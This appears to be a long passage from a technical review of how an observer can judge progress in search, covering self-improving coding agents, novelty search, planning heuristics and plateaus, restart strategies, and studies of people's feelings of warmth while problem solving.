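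The lineage that led to the best agent got worse twice, in rounds 4 and 56. An overseer who discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have ended that lineage. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which did worse, but it always built on the latest agent, even a bad one. The comparison therefore shows the danger of being unable to return to an earlier agent, but not whether an archive is better than keeping only the best agent so far.

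Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, asked how well an agent's score predicts what its descendants will achieve. They compared the scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents with the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.44. Their own method pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimate = tests passed by the whole lineage / tests taken by the whole lineage

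Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 50, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 32 of 50. A has the better score, but A and its descendants together passed 43% of their tests, compared with 60% for B and its descendants. With precautions against counting the best descendant's own results, this lineage-based estimate correlated with later success at between 0.51 and 0.87, depending on the benchmark and the weighting. In the least favourable comparison, it led by only 0.51 to 0.44.

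The final agent solved 34 of 60 issues, two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's in the same experiment. The difference could be luck, but the search took less than half the computing time. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system, using a newer model, that reached 78.3% on the same 60 issues. An observer can judge an agent without descendants only by its own score, and must let a weak agent continue for a while to find out whether it was a stepping stone.

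### Does the archive earn its keep?

Some recent results show that productive search doesn't always require an elaborate archive. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared two much simpler methods with a purpose-built system on the same budget, and at least one of the two matched or beat it in every setting. One method generates many independent programs with a language model and keeps the best, while the other prompts the model with some earlier programs that ran successfully to generate more. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, at a total cost of $28, from a script that keeps only the single best program instead of an archive. These problems may not be very deceptive, or the language model's prior knowledge may let it skip the dead ends.

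An archive can also fill with work of little value. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four program-evolving systems, each 100 rounds long. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program typically descended from the starting program through only four to six edits, and most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to it. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of edit, though structural changes were more likely to raise the score.

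Some of this may have been useful. A deleted line can be worth restoring after the rest of the program has changed, and the system can learn from a dead branch what to avoid. An observer can count restored lines during the run but can't tell which branches were dead until it ends. Timing is a poor guide to whether the work was useful, because on the mathematical problems the typical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through its budget, after long stretches without improvement.

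### Novelty without end

Novelty search worked in the maze partly because the maze had outer walls. Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so that a robot could drive into unlimited empty space, and repeated the harder task. Novelty search now succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the distance score in 2 of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outside the maze, a robot could always reach somewhere new by changing direction slightly, without learning anything about the maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Software also puts few limits on novelty, since a coding agent can always write another script that differs from all its previous ones.

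The number of possible behaviours is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of only at the end, which made many more behaviours count as different. Novelty search still solved the walled maze about as quickly. They suggest this is because their algorithm starts with simple networks, and complicated, erratic behaviour needs complicated ones. However, the description still contained only positions in the maze, which are relevant to solving it. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the description includes features unrelated to the task.

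A second, related objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as different. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) observes that researchers design descriptions of behavior by hand, using what they know about the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward therefore all depend on the designer's beliefs. In the maze, someone who knows that the goal is a location would naturally describe a robot by its final position.

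How behavior is described matters a great deal. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots in opposite corners could now count as the same, so a stepping stone in one corner could be mistaken for a dead end in the other. A coarse description did much less harm as long as it distinguished distant places. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, novelty search still found the goal but needed about three times as many attempts. Similarly, Go-Explore's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose about fortyfold when its cells were based on details such as the room number and the keys the player held.

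### Minimal criteria

One reply to the first objection is to count novelty only when it meets a minimal criterion. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from biology, where organisms can live in very different ways but must all reproduce for their lineages to continue. In the maze without outer walls, the criterion could require the robot to finish inside the original boundary. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a minimal criterion, since it discards any agent that can no longer edit code.

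A minimal criterion also requires knowledge of the task, but less than a distance score does, because the designer only has to know what would be useless, not which direction leads to the goal. However, the criterion can rule out stepping stones. For example, a coding agent that had to keep every test passing after every edit could never carry out a large reorganisation that temporarily breaks the program.

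Another option is to reward both novelty and closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley cite a replication of their maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while the combination found more exact ones. A person can also supply the missing judgement by picking out promising stepping stones, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* proposes. But *EvoMaestro* (2026) reports that program-evolving systems mostly run automatically and give experts few ways to steer them, and it adds an interface for doing so.

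### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) offers a more general way to separate interesting novelty from noise. It defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things the system produces both novel and learnable. Because this definition depends on the system's output, an agent with an open-ended goal may well not meet it.

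The observer watches the system and tries to predict what it will produce. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting output *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs. The output is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a later output that is harder to predict:

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* with expected ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > expected ℓ(*t*, *T*)

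It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given output easier to predict:

for every *t* < *t′* < *T*, expected ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < expected ℓ(*t*, *T*)

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows another laboratory's papers. The papers are novel if later ones keep getting more surprising given what the student knows now, and learnable if reading the earlier ones helps the student to anticipate the next. Here are some made-up errors for three systems:

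| Output | Error on output 11 after seeing 10 | Error on output 20 after seeing 10 | Error on output 20 after seeing 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same result each time | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random television channels | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Results that build on each other | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The first system is never novel. The second surprises the observer, but its history doesn't help the observer predict what comes next. Only the third is both novel and learnable. Learnability is related to the learning progress described in the previous section, but here the observer learns, whether or not the agent does. Hughes and colleagues regard learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. They suggest that people, language models or a separate prediction algorithm could act as observers, so someone overseeing a long run could in principle check for novelty and learnability during the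 run.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A mouse can't learn from a system's aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues discuss an agent that practised a huge range of simulated tasks, where novelty began to level off after about a month of training. By their definition the system was open-ended for that month, so a good record so far doesn't guarantee that more time will be well spent.

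Applying the definition still requires some knowledge of the task, because Hughes and colleagues leave the observer to choose which features of the output to predict, and that choice determines what counts as interesting. A system can also pass both tests without having looked everywhere it should. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, is one of their main examples of an open-ended system, but researchers later beat Go programs of a similar design with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

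## A planner stuck on a plateau

The straight-line distance that misled the maze robots is a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal. Heuristics are widely used in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A planner has a model of what every action does, so it can test plans without carrying them out. But the number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the planner needs a heuristic to choose which states to explore first.

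Greedy best-first search is one of the simplest ways to use a heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. The planner keeps a list of states it has found but not yet examined. At each step it takes the state with the lowest estimate, finds every state one action away, and adds the new ones to the list. An observer can measure progress by the lowest estimate so far, which reaches zero at the goal. A plateau is a stretch of search in which this number, or whichever other progress measure is used, does not improve.

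### The Sussman anomaly

In the early 1970s, Gerald Sussman described a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest solution has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

An obvious measure of progress is the number of goals satisfied. There are two goals, A on B and B on C, and neither holds at the start. Putting B on C satisfies one of them. But A is now under both C and B, so the agent has to take B off again and needs five moves in total. The correct first move is to put C on the table, which satisfies neither goal.

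A greedy best-first search that counts goals recovers quickly. It examines the tower first, finds that the only move from there leads back to the start, and goes on to the other states on its list. An agent that had moved the blocks would have to undo the move, and an observer would see the agent's count of satisfied goals drop from one to zero just as it began to correct its mistake.

### Ignoring what actions undo

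A better heuristic comes from solving an easier version of the problem. In planning, each action makes some facts true and others false. Suppose actions never made anything false, so that a block, once moved, was in both its old place and its new one. The number of actions needed to reach the goal in this relaxed problem is a useful estimate of the real number, and never exceeds it. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, studied this estimate in detail.

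At the start of Sussman's puzzle, the relaxed estimate is 3. These are the values after each possible first move:

| First move | Goals satisfied | Relaxed estimate | Moves really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C onto B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C to the table | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only the correct move lowers the relaxed estimate. Finding the shortest relaxed plan can take too long in large problems, so practical planners such as FF approximate it.

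### Exits

Hoffmann uses "plateau" for a region of states that have the same estimate and are all reachable from one another. An exit is a state with that same estimate from which a single action leads to a lower one. A plateau is a bench if the planner can reach an exit without the estimate changing, and a local minimum if the estimate has to rise first. The exit distance is the number of actions to the nearest exit.

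Whether a state is a local minimum depends on the heuristic. If the planner counts unsatisfied goals, the tower with B on C and C on A is a local minimum with an exit distance of three. The agent has to move B to the table, C to the table, and B back onto C before its next move can improve the count. With the relaxed estimate, the same tower is on a bench, one move from an exit. Taking B off returns the agent to the start, where the estimate is still 3 and the correct move lowers it.

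Hoffmann analysed 30 standard planning domains, which are families of problems such as delivering parcels or stacking blocks. In 24 of them, the relaxed estimate detects every dead end, if there are any. In 17 of those 24, the exit distance from local minima has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the problem, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima. In 12 of the 17, the exit distance from benches also has such a limit, for example one action in a parcel-delivery domain and four in a domain about satellites that take pictures.

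FF escapes from a plateau by trying all sequences of one action, then of two, and so on. If each state allows ten actions, FF searches about a thousand sequences to find an exit three actions away, and about a million to find one six actions away. FF did very well in 11 of the 12 domains with both limits. The proofs apply to the exact relaxed estimate and to solvable problems, but Hoffmann reports experiments in which FF's approximation behaved similarly in many domains.

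These results suggest that an observer can't judge a plateau by its length alone. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The relaxed estimate equals the number of discs not yet in their final position, and the largest disc can't move until all the others are out of its way. With ten discs, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, and the estimate doesn't improve until move 512.

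Whether a planner gets stuck also depends on how the problem is described. Hoffmann found no local minima when blocks move directly from place to place, but when a robot arm has to pick up and put down each block as separate actions, there are local minima with exits arbitrarily far away. To rebuild a tall tower on top of another block, the arm first has to take the whole tower apart, and the estimate gets worse as it does so. In other domains, the estimate can suggest that the goal is reachable when it no longer is. If a truck has burned too much fuel to finish its deliveries, a relaxed plan may still exist, because relaxed actions don't use up fuel.

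Cohen and Beck, in *Local Minima, Heavy Tails, and Search Effort for GBFS*, found that a single local minimum can account for much of the work in a greedy best-first search. They measured its depth as the difference between the lowest estimate inside it and the estimate at the state where the search got out. Across six domains, the depth of the deepest local minimum correlated at 0.73 to 0.98 with the logarithm of the number of states examined, so each further unit of depth multiplied the work. But nobody can measure this depth during the run, because it depends on where the search eventually gets out.

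### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the problem. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) used landmarks to break problems into smaller ones. In Sussman's puzzle, A has to move, so "nothing is on A" is a landmark even though it isn't a goal. A planner that counts landmarks can give some credit for moving C off A and onto the table.

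Four landmarks about where blocks are and whether anything is on them are false at the start: nothing is on A, C is on the table, A is on B, and B is on C. Moving C to the table makes the first two true and leaves two. Each of the other first moves makes only one true and leaves three, so it also looks like progress. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planner that also counts landmarks it will have to achieve again. Putting B on C brings this count back to four, because it covers C, which the agent must uncover before it can clear A. Putting C on B does the same, because it covers B, which must be clear before A can go on it. Only moving C to the table lowers this count.

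Hoffmann and colleagues also look for a sensible order. The agent should put B on C before A on B, because otherwise it has to take A off again. In tests on eight domains, this information consistently made two versions of FF faster, though their plans were usually slightly longer. It also sped up another planner in about half of the domains.

Landmarks have several weaknesses as a measure of progress. Proving that a fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as planning itself, so planners find only some of them. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that a plan needs each landmark only once, and acknowledge that this isn't always true. Counting landmarks treats them as equally far apart, so an agent that has achieved ten out of twelve may still have most of its work ahead. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022) points out that the count depends on the path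 taken, so two runs in the same state can have different counts. Landmarks also can't show that a problem is impossible, because if there are no solutions, every fact is trivially true in all of them and therefore a landmark.

Real tasks rarely come with proven landmarks. Most people who fix a bug reproduce it first, but a coding agent can sometimes find the fault just by reading the code. An observer who treated reproducing the bug as a landmark might mistake this shortcut for a lack of progress.

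### How much of the search is left

A planner can also use its heuristic to forecast when it will finish. Thayer, Stern and Lelis (2012), in *Are We There Yet?*, define search progress as the share of the total work already done, measured in states generated:

progress = states generated so far / (states generated so far + states still to generate)

The second number in the denominator is unknown until the search ends. The velocity-based estimator works it out from the speed at which the lowest estimate has fallen:

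velocity = (starting estimate − lowest estimate) / states generated so far

states still to generate = lowest estimate / velocity

Suppose the estimate starts at 40 and the lowest estimate after 1,000 states is 30. The velocity is 0.01 per state, so the planner should need another 3,000 states and is 25% done. If it then generates 4,000 more states and the lowest estimate is still 30, the velocity drops to 0.002 and the forecast rises to 15,000 more states. Progress is now 5,000 out of 20,000, which is still 25%. The forecast will keep growing and progress will stay at 25% until the planner finds a state with a lower estimate.

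Thayer and colleagues compared it with three other kinds of estimator. One multiplies the lowest estimate by the average delay between finding a state and examining it. That delay tends to grow when the search keeps switching between alternatives. Path-based estimators measure progress by how far along its path a state seems to be. The distribution-based estimator counts the states found so far at each estimated distance from the goal and fits a curve to predict the final counts.

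They tested these on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame, and on 100 large grids where each step has a weight that depends on the row. With A*, which looks for the plan with the lowest total weight, the best estimators came within five percentage points of the true progress. Greedy best-first search was much harder to predict. On the grids, the velocity-based estimator was often wrong by more than 30 points, while the best alternatives were wrong by no more than 20. On the 15-puzzle, even the best estimator was wrong by about 25 points on average, which is about how far off a constant estimate of 50 percent would have been.

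Thayer and colleagues suggest that the lowest estimate usually drops quickly at the start of a greedy search. If it falls from 40 to 20 within the first few states, an estimator based on it will show the search as half done. A more accurate heuristic also made the progress estimates more accurate. The paper reports much larger errors for the velocity-based estimator than for the path-based one for greedy search, which is puzzling because the published formulas always give the same progress for both. The programs presumably differed in some detail missing from the formulas.

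Other methods estimate the size of the whole search. *Online Search Cost Estimation for SAT Solvers* (2009) describes one that Donald Knuth proposed in 1975 for searches that branch like a tree. It follows one random path, multiplies the numbers of choices along the way to estimate how many states are at each level, and adds up the levels. If there are three choices, then two, then two, it estimates 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 22 states. Later methods estimate the size while the search is running, but they perform poorly on most problems that have a solution, because they predict the time needed to search the whole tree and a solver can stop as soon as it finds one solution.

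A program that has to cover every possibility can at least report how much it has covered. *Exact classical bounds of bipartite correlation Bell inequalities using improved branch-and-bound* (2026) does this for a quantum physics problem in which a program looks for the best combination of plus and minus signs. The program counts every combination it has checked or ruled out. With 20 signs to choose, there are about a million combinations. If the program rules out a branch after fixing five signs, it covers 32,768 of them in one step. Coverage can only rise, so it shows that work is accumulating. But because a single step can cover so much, the paper warns against using coverage to predict the remaining time.

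*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adapts Thayer and colleagues' definition of progress to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Progress is the length written so far divided by the expected total length. This measures how close the model is to finishing, not whether it is close to a correct answer.

A planner can also react to a plateau without forecasting anything. *Learning Neural Search Policies for Classical Planning* (2019) trains a planner to choose its search technique based on a few running statistics, including the starting and lowest estimates, the time elapsed, the number of states examined since the lowest estimate last changed, and how many of the generated states were new. An observer with access to the search could track the same numbers.

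### Elapsed time as evidence

Even without a heuristic, an observer knows how long a run has lasted. Suppose a solver makes some of its choices at random, and half of its runs take 10 steps while the other half take 10,000. A run takes 5,005 steps on average, but one that hasn't finished after 10 steps will need another 9,990. If the solver restarts whenever 10 steps pass without a solution, it needs two attempts on average, or 20 steps.

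Real solvers can behave much like this. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran randomised solvers up to 10,000 times on the same problem. These solvers build a solution piece by piece and backtrack when they hit a contradiction. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found one after 1,000,000. So a quarter of the runs that were unsolved after 1,000 backtracks were still unsolved after a million.

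Gomes and colleagues describe such run times as heavy-tailed. For large *x*, the chance that a run takes longer than *x* is roughly

P(run time > *x*) ≈ *C* · *x*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant and α is between 0 and 2. The smaller α is, the more common extremely long runs are. In the eight cases they measured, α was between 0.10 and 0.67, and for any value up to 1 the formula implies an infinite average. (A real search has finitely many possibilities, so its tail must end somewhere.)

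If α is 0.5, a run that has reached the tail has a 71% chance of lasting at least twice as long as it already has, and an even chance of lasting at least four times as long. The median remaining wait is therefore about three times the time already elapsed, or about three more hours after one hour and thirty more after ten.

Gomes and colleagues think that very long runs begin with a few unlucky choices. The solver gets an important early decision wrong and then tries a huge number of ways to settle the rest, none of which can work. Every step may be new, so checking only for repetition would not reveal the problem. Cohen and Beck found heavy tails in greedy best-first search as well. Across the six planning domains in *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning*, the heavy tails tended to appear in loosely constrained problems, where most runs are easy.

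### Choosing when to restart

If every attempt is independent, the average cost of a restart rule is

average total = average length of an attempt / share of attempts that succeed

where an attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches the cutoff. In the example with 10 and 10,000 steps, a cutoff of 10 gives 10/0.5 = 20 steps. A cutoff of 100 gives 55/0.5 = 110. With a cutoff of 9, no attempt ever succeeds.

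Gomes and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on a large logistics problem, in which trucks and planes deliver packages:

| Backtracks allowed per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Average backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With restarts, the solver took 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original version without randomness. At the best cutoff, more than 99% of attempts ended without a solution. Many of them would eventually have found one, so these were false stops, but that hardly mattered because a new attempt took so little time.

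Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing how run times vary. Michael Luby and colleagues devised a schedule for when nobody knows. The lengths of the attempts are powers of two, and after every two attempts of the same length comes one that is twice as long:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The schedule makes short attempts often, in case one is enough, but always gets to longer ones eventually. In the example with 10 and 10,000 steps, it takes about 140 steps on average. That is seven times as many as with the best cutoff, but far fewer than the 5,005 without restarts. In the worst case, no schedule chosen without knowing the run times can beat it by more than a constant factor. But Gomes and colleagues found that in practice the schedule was often too slow to reach a useful length, and that trying a few cutoffs worked better on their problems.

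### When restarting hurts

Restarting helps when a run that has lasted a while is less promising than a fresh one. Two other solvers don't meet this condition. One has a 1% chance of success at every step, however long it has been running, so restarting makes no difference. The other searches 100 equally likely places in a random order and loses its record of which ones it has checked whenever it restarts, so restarting slows it down on average.

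| Solver | Average steps without restarts | Average steps when restarting every 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of runs take 10 steps, half 10,000 | 5,005 | 20 |
| 1% chance of success at every step | 100 | 100 |
| Checks 100 places one by one | 50.5 | 95.5 |

For the second solver, elapsed time is no evidence of how much longer it will take, so restarting does no harm as long as the restart itself takes no time. The third, like the agent testing ten modules for a bug, is more likely to succeed on its next try after each failure, so restarting throws away useful work and nearly doubles the time needed. Someone who knows only that 10 steps have passed without success cannot tell the three solvers apart.

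Restarting can also prevent a solver from discovering that a problem has no solution. The solver has to rule out every possibility to prove this, and if the cutoff is always too short for that, it will restart forever. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails in the unsolvable problems they examined, so restarts had no unusually long runs to cut short.

Restarts also work badly on tightly constrained problems. Cohen and Beck built a version of greedy best-first search that restarts after 16 backward steps, then 24, then 36 and so on, where a backward step means examining a state with a higher estimate than the one before. They tested it on 1,000 random problems from the NoMystery planning domain. With loose constraints, the typical search without restarts met no local minimum, but the deepest one in any search had a depth of 13. Restarts reduced that maximum to 6. With tight constraints,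 the typical search met a local minimum with a depth of 9, so a new attempt was likely to get stuck too. The maximum depth was 14 without restarts and 15 with them, and the restarting version did more work overall.

A restart can keep some of the previous attempt's work. In the coding experiment from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, restarts helped much only when the new attempt could reuse the stopped one's edits.

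## People judging how close they are to a solution

A planner's heuristic is a formula, so anyone can check how it produces its estimate. People solving a problem also have some sense of how close they are, and psychologists have studied it by asking them. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw thought that people search much as a planner does, comparing where they are with where they want to be and taking a step if it makes them "warmer", as in the children's game. If so, people should feel steadily warmer as they approach a solution, and an observer could follow their progress by asking every so often how warm they feel.

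### Warmth ratings

*Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) tested this idea with two kinds of problem. People usually solve the first kind in steps, as they do an algebra exercise or the Towers of Hanoi. On the second kind, they tend to run out of ideas (an impasse) and then suddenly see the problem in a new way (an insight). For example, if water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake after 60 days, on which day do they cover half of it? The answer is day 59, one day before the lake is full, though it is tempting to start calculating from the first day.

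While people worked, the experimenter clicked every 15 seconds to prompt them to mark their warmth on a short line from cold to hot. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers tried five problems of each kind, and 19 of them produced usable data. The others had solved no problems of one kind, or had solved them too quickly to give any ratings. The second experiment used algebra exercises from a school textbook as the step-by-step problems. Of its 73 students, 39 produced usable ratings.

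In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth rose gradually on algebra and rose little on the insight problems. To measure the difference, Metcalfe and Wiebe took pairs of problems that the same person had solved, one of each kind, and checked on which one warmth had risen faster. They summarised the result with a correlation called gamma:

gamma = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the opposite order) / (pairs in either order)

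Gamma averaged 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A gamma of 0.35 means that warmth rose faster on the algebra problem in about 68% of pairs and on the insight problem in the rest. The pattern is real, but it would often mislead an observer with ratings for only one problem.

The second experiment also tested predictions. Before starting, students ranked five unsolved problems of one kind by how likely they were to solve each within four minutes, and gave a probability for each. Gamma now compares this ranking with the results. Suppose a student solves the problems ranked first and third. There are six ways to pair a solved problem with an unsolved one, and the student put the solved one higher in five of them, so gamma is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. These are the averages for the 48 students with usable predictions:

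| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Gamma for the student's own ranking | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gamma for a ranking by how many students solved each problem | 0.60 | 0.77 |

On insight problems, the students' forecasts had a gamma of 0.08, which is not reliably different from guessing. They were overconfident about both kinds of problem. Someone who knew only how many students had solved each problem could predict an individual's results better than that individual could. (The group ranking included each student's own result, but this made up only about 2% of it.) When other people have already attempted a task, their success rate may be better evidence than the solver's own forecast, though language models' forecasts of their own success need separate tests.

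Metcalfe and Wiebe also describe a study Metcalfe published in 1986, in which people rated their "warmth", or how close they felt to a solution, every ten seconds. On 78% of the problems and anagrams that people solved correctly, warmth rose by at most one point on a ten-point scale over the whole attempt. It climbed more steadily before wrong answers, so a steady climb on these problems was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

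So low, flat warmth ratings are poor evidence that someone is flailing, at least on a problem that needs an insight, but they aren't evidence of a coming breakthrough either. The comparison between algebra and insight problems used only problems that people solved, so it can't show how the ratings change when someone runs out of time without finding a solution. An observer also can't be sure which kind of problem a person is facing. Metcalfe and Wiebe chose problems that other researchers had already labelled as insight problems, and admitted that they had no well-defined criterion of their own. They proposed using the warmth pattern itself as the definition, so the same problem could require an insight from one person and not from another. An observer can't apply this definition while the person is still working, because the pattern is complete only once the person has found the solution.

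### Magic tricks and word puzzles

Algebra exercises and riddles differ in more than the need for an insight, such as in how much they depend on schooling. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, avoided this problem by using a single set of tasks. They showed 51 students 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks and asked how the magician had done them. The students saw each video up to three times, rated their warmth up to five times, and pressed a key when they thought they knew the answer. They then reported whether it had come in an Aha! moment, which the researchers described as a solution appearing out of nowhere.

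This time, warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale before Aha! solutions and 0.3 points before the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this is weak evidence that the two kinds of solution feel the same beforehand. Only 212 of the 971 answers in the main analysis had enough ratings for the comparison, and only 50 of those were Aha! solutions. Metcalfe and Wiebe's first experiment had room for 40 ratings per problem. Warmth also barely rose before solutions without an Aha!, where a rise should have been easiest to find, so there may have been too few ratings to detect one.

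Hedne and colleagues also point out that their students could give an answer they doubted, whereas people in the 1987 experiments had to be certain before answering. Some of those people may have settled on a passable answer and gradually persuaded themselves that it was right, which would make their warmth ratings rise steadily. This could also explain why warmth ratings rose before wrong answers in the 1986 study.

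A later study, *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018), supports the original finding. The researchers gave 36 people puzzles in which they had to find one word that forms a compound with each of three others. (For "power", "shoe" and "radish", the answer is "horse".) Over the last two ratings, warmth rose more steeply when people solved a puzzle with an Aha! than without one. The ratings were only about five seconds apart, so even a clear rise would have given an observer very little warning.

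Both studies relied on people's reports of an Aha! to identify insights. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, doubt that these reports show how someone found a solution. They gave 377 students four puzzles that usually tempt people into a wrong first move, and asked each student which move they considered first. The Aha! was strongest among students whose first move was correct. If it marked an escape from a wrong approach, it should have been strongest among those who started badly and recovered. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an Aha! from several cues, including pleasure at having found the answer and how easily it came.

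An Aha! isn't a reliable sign that the work is finished, either. In the magic-trick study, 57% of Aha! solutions were correct, compared with 37% of the others. But when the students later saw four possible explanations of each trick, those who had reached a wrong answer with an Aha! picked the one closest to their own answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for wrong answers without an Aha!.

### Schoenfeld's timelines

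An observer can also look at what people do when an approach isn't working. Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to think mathematically*, recorded people working on unfamiliar mathematics problems and drew timelines of when they read, analysed, explored, planned, carried out a plan or verified the result.

One of Schoenfeld's timelines of problem solving shows two students who read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for the rest of their 20 minutes, despite clear evidence that they were getting nowhere. Afterwards they couldn't say how the approach would have helped them. Schoenfeld had more than 100 recordings of high-school and college students, and in about 60% of the attempts the students chose a direction quickly and never reconsidered it.

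Another timeline shows a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. At the start, the mathematician had fewer of the necessary facts and procedures readily available than most of the students. The mathematician spent more than half of the time making sense of the problem, and had many ideas that could have led nowhere, but kept commenting on the state of the solution, dropped the ideas that weren't helping, and solved the problem.

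Based on these timelines, we can judge solvers by whether they check their direction and act on what they find. A solver fails this test by noticing that an approach is failing and continuing anyway, or by changing approach every minute for no reason. The number of false leads is much less informative, since the mathematician had more of them than the students who stuck to one idea.

A made-up example shows how much checking can help. Suppose a problem has four plausible approaches, and the only one that works takes eight minutes. A solver with 20 minutes who picks one at random and never reconsiders will succeed 25% of the time. A solver who can recognise a wrong approach after four minutes will always succeed, because ruling out all three wrong approaches takes only 12 minutes. If this solver also mistakenly abandons the right approach 30% of the time and never returns to it, the success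 rate is 70%. So even quite unreliable checks can be worthwhile, but they have to come early. If recognising a wrong approach took eight minutes, the solver would have time to try only two approaches and would succeed at most half the time.

Schoenfeld taught a problem-solving course in which students worked in small groups, and he could interrupt them at any time to ask what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it helped them. At first the students had no good answers, so they began discussing the questions in advance, and by the end of the term this had become a habit. An observer can ask these questions of someone who is far from a solution, and that person can answer them well without feeling close to one.

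After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the pattern of choosing quickly and never reconsidering. One pair dropped their first approach, which was based on an unfounded assumption, after a few minutes. They spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations for their second, until one of them said that they were getting nowhere and should start again. They soon found a solution. Abandoning the first two approaches had left them enough time for a third, but an observer who stopped them before it would have seen only two failures. Schoenfeld reports that students solved more problems after the course, although better checking was only one of its goals and may not explain all of the improvement.

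Rott (2013), in *Process Regulation in the Problem-Solving Processes of Fifth Graders*, looked for the same pattern among German pupils aged 10 to 12. Rott classed an attempt as a "wild goose chase", Schoenfeld's term, if the pupils analysed or explored the problem but never planned a solution, carried out a plan or verified a result. Of the 32 such attempts, 27 failed, while 40 of the other 56 succeeded. This link may exist partly because pupils who have already found a good idea have something to plan and verify. The pupils had volunteered for a mathematics club, so they weren't typical of their age group.

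Rott's study also shows that the criterion is hard to apply. The researchers agreed fairly well on which phase of work they were watching, but they couldn't reliably use Schoenfeld's descriptions to identify when pupils assessed their own progress, and had to switch to another coding system. Failing to check can also make people stop too early. When Rott asked how many squares there are on a chessboard, 10 of 19 pupils answered 64 within three minutes, overlooking the larger squares. He left these attempts out of the comparison.

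### Nine dots and four lines

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle developed a theory, known as progress monitoring, of what makes people notice that an approach has failed. *What makes an insight problem?* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2003) explains how the theory works. People estimate how much progress each move has to make and choose moves that make at least that much. They look for a new kind of move only when the available ones fall short.

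The main example is a puzzle in which people must cross out nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four connected straight lines and without lifting the pen. Fewer than 5% of people typically manage it in ten minutes. The solution requires lines that turn outside the square, which the rules allow but few people try.

According to the theory, people compare each line with this requirement:

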